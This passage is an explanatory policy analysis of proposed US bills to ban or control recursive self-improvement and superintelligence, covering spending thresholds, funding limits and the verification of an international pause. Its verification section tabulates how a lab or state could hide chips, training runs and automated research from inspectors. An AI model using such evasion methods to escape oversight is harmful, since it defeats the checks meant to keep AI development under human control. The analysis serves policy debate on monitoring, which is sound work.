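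The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes much further. It would forbid superintelligence permanently and, after the pause on advanced development, require federal approval before new systems are released. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits, even inside a company. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the first trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

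Reason magazine, which opposes the bill, argues that the clause on automating AI research covers AI that the leading companies already have. The sponsors' press release supports that reading, since it lists automating research to build smarter AI among the things models can now do. Reason considers this a flaw, but the sponsors may not, because they want advanced development to stop. A better objection is that the clause has no threshold. "Automate" could mean doing 1% of the research or all of it, and the ban on possession, if read literally, might apply to customers who use the same models for ordinary programming.

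According to Reason, recklessness would be enough for a criminal conviction, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The lack of a number matters much more with punishments this severe than it would in a reporting law.

The definition of superintelligence changed while the sponsors were preparing the bill. An early summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, which would have banned AGI. The later version covers only systems that exceed people across most domains. The change may make little practical difference, because an AI that equals people at most work could also automate AI research and would fall under the precursor clause.

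In November, Casar called for a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement and might attract Republicans. When an interviewer asked how it would work, he pointed to the larger bill. That bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it, so the skinny bill would still need a definition.

A ban also requires most of the lighter controls. The government needs the same reports and auditors to detect violations, and it needs to be able to stop the work when it finds one. If Congress banned automated research before these controls existed, a dishonest company could continue with little risk of discovery while honest companies complied.

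| Bill | Who it covers | What sets off its strongest power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Developers with federal testing agreements | None (it only gathers information) | Introduced |
| Frontier Act | Developers of models above 10^26 calculations | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in July, in House committees in September |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies earning $500 million a year from AI systems that cost over $100 million in compute to develop | An incident such as loss of control | Introduced on 23 July, no committee vote by August |
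| Human Control Over AI Act | Frontier laboratories | In force from the start, until an agency approves | Planned, with only a summary in late September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Everyone | In force from the start | Introduced on 23 September, not passed |

The *FRONTIER Act* has three Republican and two Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan, which makes it one of the bills more likely to return after the current Congress ends. It would stop states from imposing their own new duties on audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risks. Large developers would have a year after enactment to publish their frameworks and arrange audits. If the limit on states took effect immediately and also suspended their current laws, there could be months with no such rules in force.

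### Whether money can be a point of control

Regulators can measure spending more easily than software progress, because companies have to track it anyway. Several of the bills already use spending to decide which companies are covered. The Frontier Act's three-year spending test has an advantage over a compute threshold because it counts all development, not only the largest training run. A company that spends heavily will stay covered for some time even if its software becomes more efficient.

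A company has to meet both the revenue and spending thresholds to enter a higher tier. King points out that a research venture could spend well over $10 billion and still escape the strictest duties because it had nothing to sell. Such a company is the kind most likely to put all its compute into self-improvement. King would require a company to meet only one of the two thresholds. Even then, a start-up like Recursive, with reported funding of $650 million, would fall short of the middle tier's $1 billion spending threshold.

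Disclosure to investors is another possibility. Anthropic's prospectus revealed more about its compute than any safety law had. A securities regulator could also ask listed developers for the breakdown of research spending that Cunningham and colleagues need. Such a rule would not cover companies that stay private, and rules for investors aim to protect them from losses rather than the public from a catastrophe.

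Some proposals would restrict funding. The Sanders-Casar bill would make it illegal to fund a system with a precursor trait, so investors would have to find out what a laboratory's models can do before investing more. Khanna's bill would require companies to carry extensive liability insurance before a release. Insurers would have a reason to inspect those companies, but they would struggle to price a risk with no history, and no insurer could pay for the worst outcomes.

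Khanna would also have his agency regulate the advanced chips that laboratories use. In March 2026, Sanders proposed the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. Like a fall in funding, such limits could delay the automation of research but would do little about an acceleration already under way, so they are most useful early. They would also affect hospitals, online shops and everyone else who uses the same data centres.

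### What a verifiable international pause would require

A pause that bound only American companies would leave them exposed to foreign rivals, so several of these proposals include international measures. For rivals to trust a pause, they would have to agree on what it forbids, know where the relevant chips are, and be able to check what those chips are doing and respond to cheating fast enough to matter. Some parts of AI development are much easier to monitor than others.

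| Activity | How others could detect it | How a cheater could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Building a large data centre | Satellite pictures and power connections | Spread the chips over many smaller sites |
| Buying advanced chips | Sales records from a small number of manufacturers | Smuggle them or buy through other companies |
| A very large training run | Inspection of known data centres | Present it as ordinary commercial work |
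| Running AI researchers on existing chips | Detailed access to what the chips are doing | Mix them with work for customers |
| Finding a better algorithm | Almost impossible without informants | Keep it in a small file |

The activities at the bottom of the table drive a software explosion. A pause on new data centres might be fairly easy to verify, but a pause on automated research would be hard to verify. Suppose an agreement lets companies keep serving customers, and inspectors can account for 99% of the computing at a company of OpenAI's size. The unaccounted-for 1% could still run 200,000 expert-level AI researchers. These hidden researchers would also need compute for experiments, which would slow them down and might lead to their detection.

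Inspections would also have to be frequent. A laboratory that secretly reached ten times today's pace could make two and a half years of progress between quarterly visits. Continuous monitoring would solve this, but companies and governments would have to give foreign inspectors, or equipment those inspectors trust, access to some of their most valuable secrets.

These problems are a reason to start work on verification before anyone needs it. Chan and colleagues want governments to fund this research and prepare tools for checking any future agreement on pace. They also suggest steps that need less trust, such as sharing information about incidents, agreeing to report early signs of an acceleration, and rehearsing an intelligence explosion in war games. Countries could also say in advance how they would try to deter a rival from scaling up automated research. That might prevent a misunderstanding,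 but threatening to attack data centres could start a conflict.

Khanna has called for an enforceable treaty between the United States and China that bans self-improving AI and monitors the leading laboratories. He wants to start with a working group of technologists from both countries. He argues that China's government has even more to fear from an AI it can't control, because Chinese society is more closed. IANS reported in September that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed at a summit to begin a dialogue on AI risks. That is still far from an agreement on inspections. The Sanders-Casar bill would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban on superintelligence through agreements, export controls and work with allies.

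Britain has chosen a less demanding goal than a pause. Downing Street announced in November that Burnham plans to use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Governments could agree on these subjects without inspecting one another's data centres, and common disclosure rules would give them some of the information that a stricter agreement would need.
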